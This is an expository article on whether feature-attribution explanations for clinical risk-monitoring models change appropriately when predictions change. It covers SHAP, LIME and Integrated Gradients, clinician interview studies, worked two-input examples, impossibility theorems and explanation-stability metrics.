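# Whether model explanations change with the prediction when a patient's condition changes

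## Predictions, attributions and what clinicians asked for

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate or die within a set period. Many of these models are too complex for people to understand directly, so developers pair them with a separate explanation method. This method usually produces a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. Most explanation methods deal with one score at a time, but patients change over hours and days, and a model used for online monitoring issues a new risk score each time new measurements arrive. Each new score can bring a new explanation, and it is not obvious how much these explanations should differ from one another.

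### One monitored patient

*Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system of this kind. It covers the first 100 days after a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from a donor, a treatment for leukaemia and related diseases. Each day the system takes 22 laboratory values from the preceding 14 days, adds five background items such as age group and diagnosis, and estimates the chance that the patient will die within the next seven days. The researchers developed it on the records of 891 patients at University Hospital Düsseldorf. One of them, patient 664, stayed in hospital throughout and died on day 69. This patient's estimated risk rose between days 5 and 13 and again, more markedly, between days 52 and 68.

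Next to the score, the system displays a heat map of what contributed to it. Each row is a laboratory value, each column is a day, and stronger colours mark larger contributions to the predicted risk. A doctor following patient 664 from day 52 onwards would have wanted the map to show why the predicted risk rose. If it had looked the same on day 68 as on day 52, it would not have explained the rise. A very different map every morning while the patient stayed the same would have been no better, since the doctor might have looked for a complication that did not exist.

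The patient's state, the recorded input, the prediction and the explanation do not always change together. A state change, meaning a real change in the patient such as a fall in blood pressure, affects the score only if it shows up in the record. In Düsseldorf, staff tested patients in poor condition more often than stable ones, and the researchers filled gaps partly by forward-filling, which repeats the last recorded value. A forward-filled value makes the patient look stable even if their condition has changed. Patient 448 died although no model's predicted risk exceeded 18%, and Rucks and colleagues link the miss to a deterioration that the laboratory values did not clearly show. No explanation of those scores could have revealed the deterioration, because the evidence was not in the input.

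A patient's recorded data can also change when their condition has not. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses and doctors at two Brisbane hospitals who used an early warning score, a formula that turns vital signs into a risk level. The clinicians complained that one-off outliers, such as a single unusually high respiratory rate, could raise the score and set off a needless alert.

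A score can stay the same while the patient's record changes, for instance when a falling temperature offsets a rising heart rate. The explanation can also differ when both the record and the score are the same. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia two lists of reasons for the same correct prediction, each produced by a different explanation method. In one scenario, the top item on the first list matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but no item on the second list did.

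### How the methods assign contributions

How the method works determines which of these changes appear in the explanation. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, counted 64 studies that reported some form of explanation and found that SHAP, LIME and feature-importance rankings were the most common choices for intensive-care sepsis models. Neural networks also allow methods that use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly.

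Most attribution methods start from a comparison. A potassium level of 5.5 raises a patient's risk only relative to some other level the patient might have had. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out that people assign blame in the same way, by imagining what would have happened without the cause. Attribution methods represent that absence with a reference input called the baseline. For a photograph, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black image. Medicine has no natural equivalent, because a heart rate of zero is not neutral. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) explained a model of clinical deterioration using the median of 100 randomly drawn training cases as the baseline, so their attributions describe how a patient's risk differs from that of a typical patient.

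Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline. If the baseline patient has a predicted risk of 10% and the actual patient a predicted risk of 40%, the attributions must total 30 percentage points. Completeness doesn't determine how to divide that total among the inputs, and methods differ in how they do this.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The calculation begins with no knowledge of the patient, when the best available guess is the model's average prediction. It then reveals the patient's values one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size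 of a step can depend on which values came before it, so the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In this formula, $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the values of the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before input $i$.

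Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has two inputs, lactate and blood pressure, and predicts a risk of 10% on average. Knowing only the patient's lactate raises the expected risk to 20%, knowing only the blood pressure raises it to 14%, and knowing both raises it to 40%. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. Blood pressure adds 4 or 20, so its value is 12. The two values add up to the 30 points between the average and the patient's own score, as completeness requires. Lundberg and Lee call completeness "local accuracy".

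The baseline in SHAP is an average over many cases, not a single reference patient. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, since 22 inputs have more than four million subsets. Software therefore uses approximations, and a common one treats the inputs as independent. Clinical measurements often violate that assumption. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, rise and fall together.

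**LIME**, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a prediction by approximating the complex model with a simple one that holds only near the case in question. It makes many altered copies of the case by randomly switching off parts of it, such as words in a text or patches in an image. It runs the original model on each copy, then fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the real case. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

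Ribeiro and colleagues ask for explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used, but only for inputs close to the case being explained. They concede that if the model is strongly non-linear even there, no faithful linear explanation may exist. LIME's weights also need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee attribute this to how LIME weights its altered versions of the case, using a rule of thumb its designers chose. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same patient can return somewhat different weights, which matters for monitoring. This is one source of repeat-run variation, the difference between explanations of the same case when someone reruns the explainer or retrains the model.

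**Integrated Gradients.** This is the method behind the heat maps for patient 664. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case, changing all the inputs together, and measures the gradient for each input along the way. An input's attribution is its average gradient on this path multiplied by the distance it travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

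Here $x$ is the case, $x'$ the baseline and $f$ the model, while $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and they advise developers to check that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and to use more steps if they do not.

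Two complete methods can still divide the same prediction differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole rise to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each number because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, but still thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

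**Saliency maps.** A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced a version that takes the gradient of the score for one class, such as "dog", with respect to each pixel and plots its size. Bright areas mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser map, which uses the gradients flowing into the network's last convolutional layer and highlights regions of the image.

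A plain gradient map has no baseline and does not satisfy completeness. It shows how the score would respond to a small change in the input, not how the input produced the score. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map attributes none of the output to the input, even though the input produced all of it. A risk score that has levelled off near its maximum would behave in the same way.

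The attributions shown to clinicians often differ from those the method calculated. Brown and colleagues standardised their attributions and showed clinicians five to seven of 55 features. Rucks and colleagues rescaled theirs to account for time, then averaged and normalised the results from five models. Such steps make a display easier to read, but the displayed numbers may no longer add up to the score. They can also hide a change in risk. If a patient's risk above the baseline doubles and every attribution doubles with it, a standardised display stays the same.

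All the baselines described here are also fixed: an average prediction, a median patient, a black image. The attributions for day 52 and day 68 each explain why that day's risk exceeds the baseline, but not why the risk rose between the two days. The doctor has to compare the maps by eye, although researchers have since built methods that explain such a change directly.

### What clinicians in Toronto asked for

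*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest early statement of how a model's explanations should behave when a patient's condition changes. It draws on interviews with ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half had completed their residency, and the others were still in training. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and took place before the hospital had introduced any such model, so that the answers could guide its design.

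Each clinician first described what "explainability" meant to them and then worked through a hypothetical scenario in which the model's output conflicted with their own assessment. In the intensive-care version, a model uses a patient's vital signs to update the probability of cardiac arrest every few minutes, and an alarm warns of an imminent arrest in a patient the clinician had not suspected was at risk. In the emergency version, a model ranks incoming patients by urgency using the first triage information, and it classifies a patient who appears generally well as high-risk. The interviewers then asked how the clinician would judge whether the alert was valid and what further information would help.

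The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables contributed to a score so they could compare them with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the model. A senior emergency clinician said that if the model departed from the current protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous". The clinicians found examples of similar past patients less useful in their time-pressed departments. Many also worried about alarm fatigue.

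Tonekaboni and colleagues report that clinicians in units such as intensive care also wanted to see "the change of state that has resulted in a certain prediction". This requires more than a list of important variables, which might show that blood pressure matters to today's score but not that a fall in pressure changed the score. The researchers found few existing methods that could provide this information and noted that those relying on attention weights, a neural network's internal weighting of its inputs, could give inconsistent results.

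From the interviews Tonekaboni and colleagues derived three criteria for judging an explanation in a clinic:

- *Domain-appropriate representation*: the explanation should suit the task and leave out what the clinician already knows or cannot use. A patient's age may matter to the model and still be useless on the screen if the follow-up is the same at every age.
- *Potential actionability*: it should inform what happens next, such as checking on the patient, ordering a test or choosing a treatment.
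- *Consistency*: it should change when the prediction changes, and only for clinically relevant reasons.

The first half of the third criterion is that explanations should be "injective", which the researchers gloss as meaning that changes in the prediction should yield discernible changes in the explanation. In mathematics, an injective mapping never sends two different things to the same place. Under that strict definition, risks of 31% and 32% could never share an explanation. The researchers' gloss is looser and more practical, since it requires a difference that somebody could notice. Tonekaboni and colleagues set no threshold for how far the prediction must move and offer no measure of when a difference in the explanation becomes discernible. In effect, the explanation should change when the prediction or the reasons for it change.

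Under the second half of the requirement, changes in the explanation should reflect only relevant clinical variability and be invariant to "underlying design variations." This is close to a demand for stability, meaning that the explanation stays the same when nothing relevant to it has changed. Design variations would include the choice of explainer or baseline and the random samples that LIME draws. Taken literally, the requirement is very hard to meet. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different attributions for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers because they divide credit by different rules, so a hospital that switched from one to the other would see its explanations change even if neither method had made an error. A more workable reading is that, with the design held fixed, any change in the explanation from one hour to the next should come from the patient.

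Neither half of the criterion is much use alone, because an explanation that changed at random with every new score would satisfy the first and one that never changed would satisfy the second. Tonekaboni and colleagues tie both halves to trust, arguing that an explanation that fails either one is not a reliable guide to action. Other researchers have since turned the criterion into a test and applied it to models of Australian hospital patients.

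The interviews support this less directly than later citations might suggest. The researchers worded the formal criterion themselves. The published interview questions don't cover whether an explanation should change when a score does, and no clinician is quoted as saying it should. The wish to see a change of state is also a paraphrase, and the paper doesn't report how many of the ten participants expressed it. The participants were a convenience sample from one children's hospital, and most already knew something about clinical machine learning. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that by the end the interviews were producing no new information on the main theme. This is some reassurance that they captured the range of views in those two departments, but not among clinicians elsewhere.

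In later interviews, clinicians again showed interest in change over time. A registrar in Brisbane told Blythe and colleagues that "the trend is the biggest thing", because some patients always have abnormal readings and only a new abnormality is worrying. Ten of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted displays to show actionable data such as physiological trends. However, a trend in heart rate differs from a change in an attribution, and an ordinary graph of the vital signs might satisfy much of this demand without any explanation method.

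The Australian evidence points the other way on the second half of the criterion. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study were not much troubled when two methods gave different reasons for the same prediction, as long as the prediction was accurate. They treated an alert as a prompt to examine the patient and expected to find the cause themselves. However, 12 of the 14 linked their trust to agreement with their own reasoning, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. Both scenarios used correct predictions and compared two explainers on one prediction. Neither showed one explainer's reasons drifting over successive predictions for a stable patient, which is the situation a monitoring system would create.

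Some evidence suggests that attributions affect what clinicians attend to. Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians in the United States to rank the five features that best indicated a patient's high risk, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. Attributions led to an average of 0.81 changes per case, compared with 0.68 for rules listing the conditions sufficient for the prediction and 0.54 for counterfactuals, which show what altered values would lower the risk. The effect is modest, at less than one change among the five ranked features, and it came from a survey in which participants reviewed five synthetic cases. Still, an attribution can redirect a clinician's attention, and it could do so even if it had changed for no good reason.

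## When an explanation should change with the prediction, and when it should not

In a model with hundreds of inputs, it is hard to say whether an explanation changed for a good reason, because nobody knows what the right explanation would have been. A model with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a hospital predicts a patient's risk with the formula

$$\text{risk} = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.2ab$$

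where $a$ is 1 if the patient's oxygen saturation is low and 0 if it is normal, and $b$ does the same for blood pressure. The last term is an interaction: it adds 0.2 only when both problems occur together. The baseline is a patient with neither problem, written (0, 0), whose risk is 0.1.

Shapley values can divide up the rest. The version used here sets every input not yet revealed to its baseline value, whereas standard SHAP averages over many cases. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this version Baseline Shapley in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. For a patient with both problems, low saturation adds 0.3 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. The same holds for low blood pressure.

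| State (a, b) | Risk | Attribution of saturation | Attribution of blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Integrated Gradients happens to give the same attributions as the other method in all four states, so what follows applies to both methods unless the text says otherwise.

### The four combinations

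When a patient's condition changes, the prediction and the explanation can each change or stay the same. Each of the four combinations is right in some cases and wrong in others.

| Prediction | Explanation | Right when | A fault when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | The attributions follow the inputs behind the change | They follow noise, or move in the wrong direction |
| Moves | Stays | The method reports the model's sensitivity to each input, which has not changed | The reader takes the explanation as an account of the score |
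| Stays | Moves | One reason has replaced another | The patient's record is the same as before |
| Stays | Stays | Nothing that the model uses has changed | One reason has replaced another and the display hides it |

A patient with low saturation moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1) when their blood pressure also falls. The risk rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the attributions go from (0.3, 0) to (0.4, 0.4). Both should change, but the attribution of saturation rises by 0.1 even though saturation stayed the same. This increase is correct because low saturation contributes more to the risk when blood pressure is also low, and the Shapley rule gives each input half of the interaction. But a doctor who compares the two explanations could easily conclude that the patient's oxygen had got worse. Only blood pressure changed, so it accounts for the whole 0.5 rise in risk, yet its attribution rose by 0.4. Subtracting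 one explanation from another therefore doesn't show what changed in the patient.

An attribution can also move in the wrong direction. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) describes a property called demand monotonicity: if a model's output never falls when an input rises, then raising that input alone should never lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley has this property, but Integrated Gradients does not. The function that returns the smaller of two numbers again shows the difference. With a baseline of (0, 0) and the second number fixed at 3, raising the first from 2 to 4 raises the output from 2 to 3. Under Integrated Gradients, the first number's attribution falls from 2 to 0 because that number is no longer the smaller one, even though raising it caused the output to rise. Its Shapley attribution rises from 1 to 1.5.

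An explanation should sometimes change even when the prediction stays the same, and this is the case people most often mistake for a fault. Suppose the first patient's saturation recovers just as their blood pressure falls, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The risk stays at 0.4, but the attributions switch from (0.3, 0) to (0, 0.3). The explanation should change because the patient now has a different problem that calls for a different response, and a doctor following the old explanation would have gone on treating the lungs.

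In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024) use a strict definition of stability, under which subtle variations in the inputs should not significantly change an explanation unless they also change the prediction. They tested this on a model that classifies people as having normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease, by comparing patients with mild impairment who had similar scores for memory, language and executive function. Among the most similar patients, the influence of those three scores varied by 0.04 or less, while the influence of sex varied by 0.89. The variation for sex is hardly instability, because patients were matched only on cognitive scores. Men could therefore be compared with women, and a model that uses sex should produce different attributions for the two.

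Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change whenever the model's behaviour does, even if the predicted class stays the same. In their toy example, slightly altered inputs keep their predicted class, but the network's internal representations of some of them move close to those of the other class. Inputs in the same class can have quite different scores, so their example is a little weaker than the swap from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the score is identical.

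When the only change is in something the model ignores, the prediction stays the same and the explanation should too. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* restates the "sensitivity" axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, under which a variable that the function does not depend on always gets an attribution of zero. The axiom also requires a non-zero attribution for an input if a case differs from the baseline only in that input and the two predictions differ. Despite its name, the axiom places no requirement on two successive states of the same patient.

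An unchanged explanation is misleading when it results from how the display groups its inputs. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas also report the influence of whole groups, such as cognitive tests or brain imaging. A display that combined saturation and blood pressure as "vital signs" would show 0.3 both before and after the swap.

In the remaining case, the prediction changes but the explanation stays the same. This happens with a plain gradient in any linear model. If risk is $0.1 + 0.2u + 0.1v$, the gradient is (0.2, 0.1) for every patient, whatever their risk. The gradient correctly describes how strongly the model responds to each input, but it is useless for explaining why one patient's risk has just risen. Complete methods rule this combination out, although a plot of their attributions can still hide the change.

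### What completeness guarantees

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the patient's inputs at two times, $x'$ the baseline and $\phi_i$ the attribution of input $i$. Completeness holds at both times:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x_1) = f(x_1) - f(x'), \qquad \sum_i \phi_i(x_2) = f(x_2) - f(x')$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the baseline. Writing $\Delta$ for the change between the two times,

$$\sum_i \Delta\phi_i = \Delta f \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \sum_i |\Delta\phi_i| \ge |\Delta f|$$

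The inequality holds because positive and negative changes can cancel in the plain sum but not in the sum of their sizes. A complete explanation must therefore change in total by at least as much as the prediction. From (1, 0) to (1, 1), the attributions change by 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to the 0.5 rise in risk.

The derivation holds only if the baseline prediction is the same at both times. If the hospital retrains the model overnight or recalculates its average patient, $f(x')$ changes too. Risk and baseline could then rise by the same amount while every attribution stayed the same. The guarantee also applies only to the output the method explains, which in some software is the logarithm of the odds rather than the risk shown on the screen. It does not cover LIME or plain gradients. In online monitoring, the input window also slides forward, so "lactate six hours ago" refers to a different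 blood sample each hour. The totals still add up, but tracing the change through individual measurements requires a separate decomposition theorem for moving time windows.

Even where it applies, the guarantee ensures only that the attribution of at least one of the $d$ inputs changes by $|\Delta f|/d$ or more. A heat map like the one from Düsseldorf has 308 cells, one for each laboratory value on each day. If the prediction rose by ten percentage points, each cell could in principle change by only about 0.03 points, which no doctor would see.

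There is no matching upper limit. When the prediction is constant, completeness requires only that the changes cancel, and 0.3 and −0.3 cancel as well as 3 and −3 do. The swap from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has a total absolute change of 0.6 with no change in risk. A steeper model can produce far more. Suppose

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(u - v)}}$$

with the baseline at (0, 0), so that $u$ raises the risk, $v$ lowers it, and a larger $k$ makes both effects sharper. A patient who goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a risk of 0.5 throughout. Integrated Gradients assigns nothing to either input at the start, and $k/4$ and $-k/4$ at the end. With $k = 40$, those are attributions of 10 and −10 for a risk that can only lie between 0 and 1. Shapley values behave better here, because each step in their calculation is the difference between two risks, so no attribution can exceed 1 in size. For this patient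 they come to about 0.5 and −0.5. That limit comes from the range of the risk scale. Completeness contributes nothing to it, and a swing from 0 to 0.5 behind a flat score is still large.

### How the display undoes the guarantee

The guarantee covers the calculated attributions, but a display of them can stay the same when the prediction changes. In the earlier linear model, $0.1 + 0.2u + 0.1v$ with its baseline at (0, 0), the risk at $u = v = 1$ is 0.4 and the attributions are 0.2 for $u$ and 0.1 for $v$. Doubling both inputs raises the risk by 30 percentage points, to 0.7, and the attributions to 0.4 and 0.2. A ranked list still has $u$ first and $v$ second. A heat map is also unchanged if it divides each attribution by the total, which gives two-thirds and one-third, or by the largest value, which gives 1 and 0.5.

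Normalising can also reverse the direction of a change. When the patient with low saturation develops low blood pressure, the attribution of saturation rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but its share of the total drops from 100% to 50%. A map of shares would show the oxygen problem as less important, even though it had become more dangerous.

Developers have sensible reasons for rescaling. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas normalised their values because they thought raw probabilities would demand more mental effort from clinicians. But rescaling removes the original sum of the values, the one quantity that completeness ties to the score. Developers could preserve it by keeping the same scale across predictions and showing the baseline risk beside the current risk.

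Showing only the top few inputs loses information in a different way. If a display shows seven of 55 features, as some did in the study by Brown and colleagues, and the smallest visible attribution is one percentage point, the 48 hidden features could together contribute as much as 48 points without displacing any item on the list. Maps that plot the size of each value without its sign can also hide a change. If an attribution goes from 0.2 to −0.2, the risk falls by 0.4 but the map stays the same.

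Ranks are also unreliable when attributions are close. In state (1, 1) the two inputs tie at 0.4, so a ranked display has to put one first arbitrarily. This happens often with correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear (carry nearly the same information). In its simulations with two equally important inputs, the order flipped close to half the time at every level of correlation, with little difference between two versions of SHAP. When one input was slightly more important, the order still flipped 48% of the time with one version and 34% with the other. A doctor would therefore learn very little from seeing blood pressure overtake saturation on such a list.

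### Testing the demand for injective explanations

Any complete method with a fixed baseline already passes the "injective" test that Tonekaboni and colleagues set, if the word is taken strictly. Two identical explanations have the same total attribution, so their predictions must be equal, which means that different predictions always have different explanations. The researchers also ask, more loosely, for a "discernible" change. The proof does not guarantee this because it does not show how large the difference is, and it fails if the attributions are normalised.

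An explanation can also change with every prediction without being useful. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe an "explanation" that simply returns the prediction. It is perfectly faithful but, as they put it, obviously useless. It is also injective, because every new score gets a new explanation.

The demand also does not cover changes in the reasons behind an unchanged score. States (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a risk of 0.4, and an explanation that depended on the score alone would have to be the same for both. Clinicians need something closer to a requirement that different reasons have different explanations, which completeness does not guarantee. A model that uses only body temperature might add 0.2 to the risk at both 35°C and 39°C. With one input, the attribution has to equal the whole difference from the baseline, so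 hypothermia and fever both appear as "temperature: +0.2". Showing the measured value next to its attribution solves this particular problem.

The other half of the criterion, that explanations should not change for irrelevant reasons, also has a mathematical limit. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that two requirements that seem reasonable conflict for some models: nearly identical patients should get nearly identical explanations, and an explanation should point towards a change that would improve the outcome. Their example is a website that rejects a profile picture when the person and the background are too similar in brightness. The quickest remedy is to darken the background if it is slightly darker than the person and to lighten it if it is slightly lighter, so two almost identical photographs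 can need opposite advice. An explanation that varied smoothly between them would have to pass through zero, where it would offer no advice even though either remedy would work.

Useful advice and smoothness can conflict even for a model as simple as $f(x) = x^2$ when the user wants a higher output, so a sudden jump in the explanation is not always a defect in the method. The conflict disappears for some simple models, for instance if the acceptable cases form a single convex region, one with no dents or gaps. Fokkema and colleagues suggest presenting all the useful directions together, which would let the set of options change gradually. But they would put useful advice ahead of smoothness when the two conflict. A monitoring display that only reports past contributions does not offer such advice, so the theorem does not justify sudden jumps in what it shows.

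### Whether an attribution predicts the model's next move

Clinicians may also use an explanation to predict how the risk would change if the patient's condition changed. They may infer that raising blood pressure would lower the risk if its attribution is large, and that a change in pressure would hardly matter if its attribution is zero. The two-input model is a counterexample to the second inference. In state (1, 0), blood pressure has an attribution of 0, yet a fall in pressure would raise the risk from 0.4 to 0.9. A different model, with risk equal to $0.1 + 0.3a$, does not depend on blood pressure at all but produces the same attributions for this patient, so clinicians could not tell from the explanation which of the two models produced it.

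*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general, not specific to cases like this patient's, where blood pressure sits exactly at the baseline. The result covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model.

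Suppose a model's only input is lactate, and it predicts a risk of 0.1 at the baseline lactate and 0.4 at the patient's. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.3. The risk might rise steadily between those points, or it might peak at 0.6 and then start to fall. A further rise in lactate would increase the risk in the first model and reduce it in the second, but the attribution is 0.3 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to many inputs. They choose any behaviour for the model near the patient, then adjust the model further away, where the baseline lies, to produce any attribution they want.

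They state the theorem as a test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the patient, such as "risk rises with this input" and "risk falls with it". Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user recognises each description when it is true, taking the worst case over all the models that fit it. Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin gets 50% on both. The theorem states that

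$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for every possible way of using the attribution. The two rates can never add up to more than the coin-flipper's 100%.

Two conditions must hold. The input must be able to vary in a range around the patient's value, with some of the baseline cases outside that range. The family of possible models must also include functions made of straight pieces joined together, as neural networks of moderate size do. Linear models don't meet this second condition, and their attributions do reveal the response. The proof uses continuous inputs, so it does not strictly cover the yes-or-no example above, although the researchers expect the same argument to work for inputs with more than a few distinct values.

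Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether attributions mislead in ordinary models, not only in the worst case. They first did a calculation for a family of curves too simple for their main theorem to cover. Under their assumptions, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the true direction of the model's response for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular records and three of images. For a sample of cases, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, both at predicting the direction of the response and at picking out the inputs that mattered. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. None of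 the data came from patient monitoring, and the tabular sets covered subjects such as wine, credit and chess.

It makes sense to test SHAP attributions as forecasts because people use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results. Günther and colleagues likewise expect doctors to use SHAP contributions to judge how a patient would fare if somebody acted on the highlighted feature. A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that an attribution accounts for the difference between a patient and a baseline, and was never meant to forecast what the model would do next. Completeness also still guarantees that the attributions add up and that they change when the score does. And the theorem compares different models on one case, whereas a doctor compares one model's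 explanations over time.

Günther and colleagues also examined what a user would have to know for such readings to be safe. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the score alone does not. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative once the depth has a known limit. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but become informative if the slope is bounded and cannot change too abruptly. Without these limits, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative, which makes it less likely that a doctor could learn how a model behaves by watching its explanations over many days.

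The positive result offers little in practice, even though hospital models do have limits on their complexity. The proof for trees of depth $K$ applies only with more than about $2^K$ cases, and a common type of clinical model adds up hundreds of trees. Combined into one, 500 trees of depth 6 could reach a depth of 3,000, which would require more than about $2^{3000}$ cases. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, but they still consider explanations a reasonable aid for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm.

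Changing the input and running the model again is a more direct method, which both the theorem and the replies leave open. For the patient in state (1, 0), setting $b$ to 1 gives 0.9, which answers the question. Continuous inputs require more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a ten-feature model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

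Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, used this idea to explain decisions to people refused credit. For each feature, they calculate the share of permitted changes that would reverse the decision. (They use "responsiveness" to describe how the prediction changes, not how the explanation changes.) In one of their examples, each of the four features with the largest SHAP scores was either impossible for the applicant to change or would not have helped if changed, while changes to two others would have led to approval. If every feature scores zero, either nothing would reverse the decision or the person would need to change several features together. In the two-input model, for example, correcting either problem alone from (1, 1) lowers the risk only to 0.4, so reaching a target of 0.2 requires improving both.

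Rerunning the model still shows only how the model behaves. It would predict a lower risk for a patient whose recorded blood pressure had returned to normal, but a drug that raises blood pressure may not treat the cause of the low pressure.

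## How stability and responsiveness are measured

Researchers can't check a model with hundreds of inputs by hand, so they reduce the behaviour of its explanations to a score. Most of these scores measure stability by comparing the explanations of two similar cases. The best-known ones divide the difference between the explanations by the change in the input, the model's internal state or its output. The choice of divisor matters a great deal, and the two-input hospital model is a good illustration because its attributions are easy to work out in all four states.

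### Dividing by the change in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. To test this for a case $x$, they search the cases close to it for the one that makes this ratio largest:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|}$$

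Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for $x$, and the double bars denote the size of a change, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is called a local Lipschitz ratio because a function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A high value means a small change in this patient's data would alter the explanation a lot. Categorical data can't change by tiny amounts, so for such data the researchers search only among real cases in the test set.

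If a patient's saturation recovers as their blood pressure falls, the inputs to the two-input model change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both inputs change by 1 and both attributions by 0.3, so the ratio is 0.3. If saturation instead stays low while blood pressure falls, one input changes by 1 and the attributions change by 0.1 and 0.4, so the ratio is 0.41. The measure is meant for smaller changes, but the arithmetic is the same. The explanations are correct in both cases, and the ratio doesn't measure this. Its scale is also arbitrary, since expressing risk in percentage points would turn 0.3 into 30. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no single value is ideal, and they use the ratio only to compare methods.

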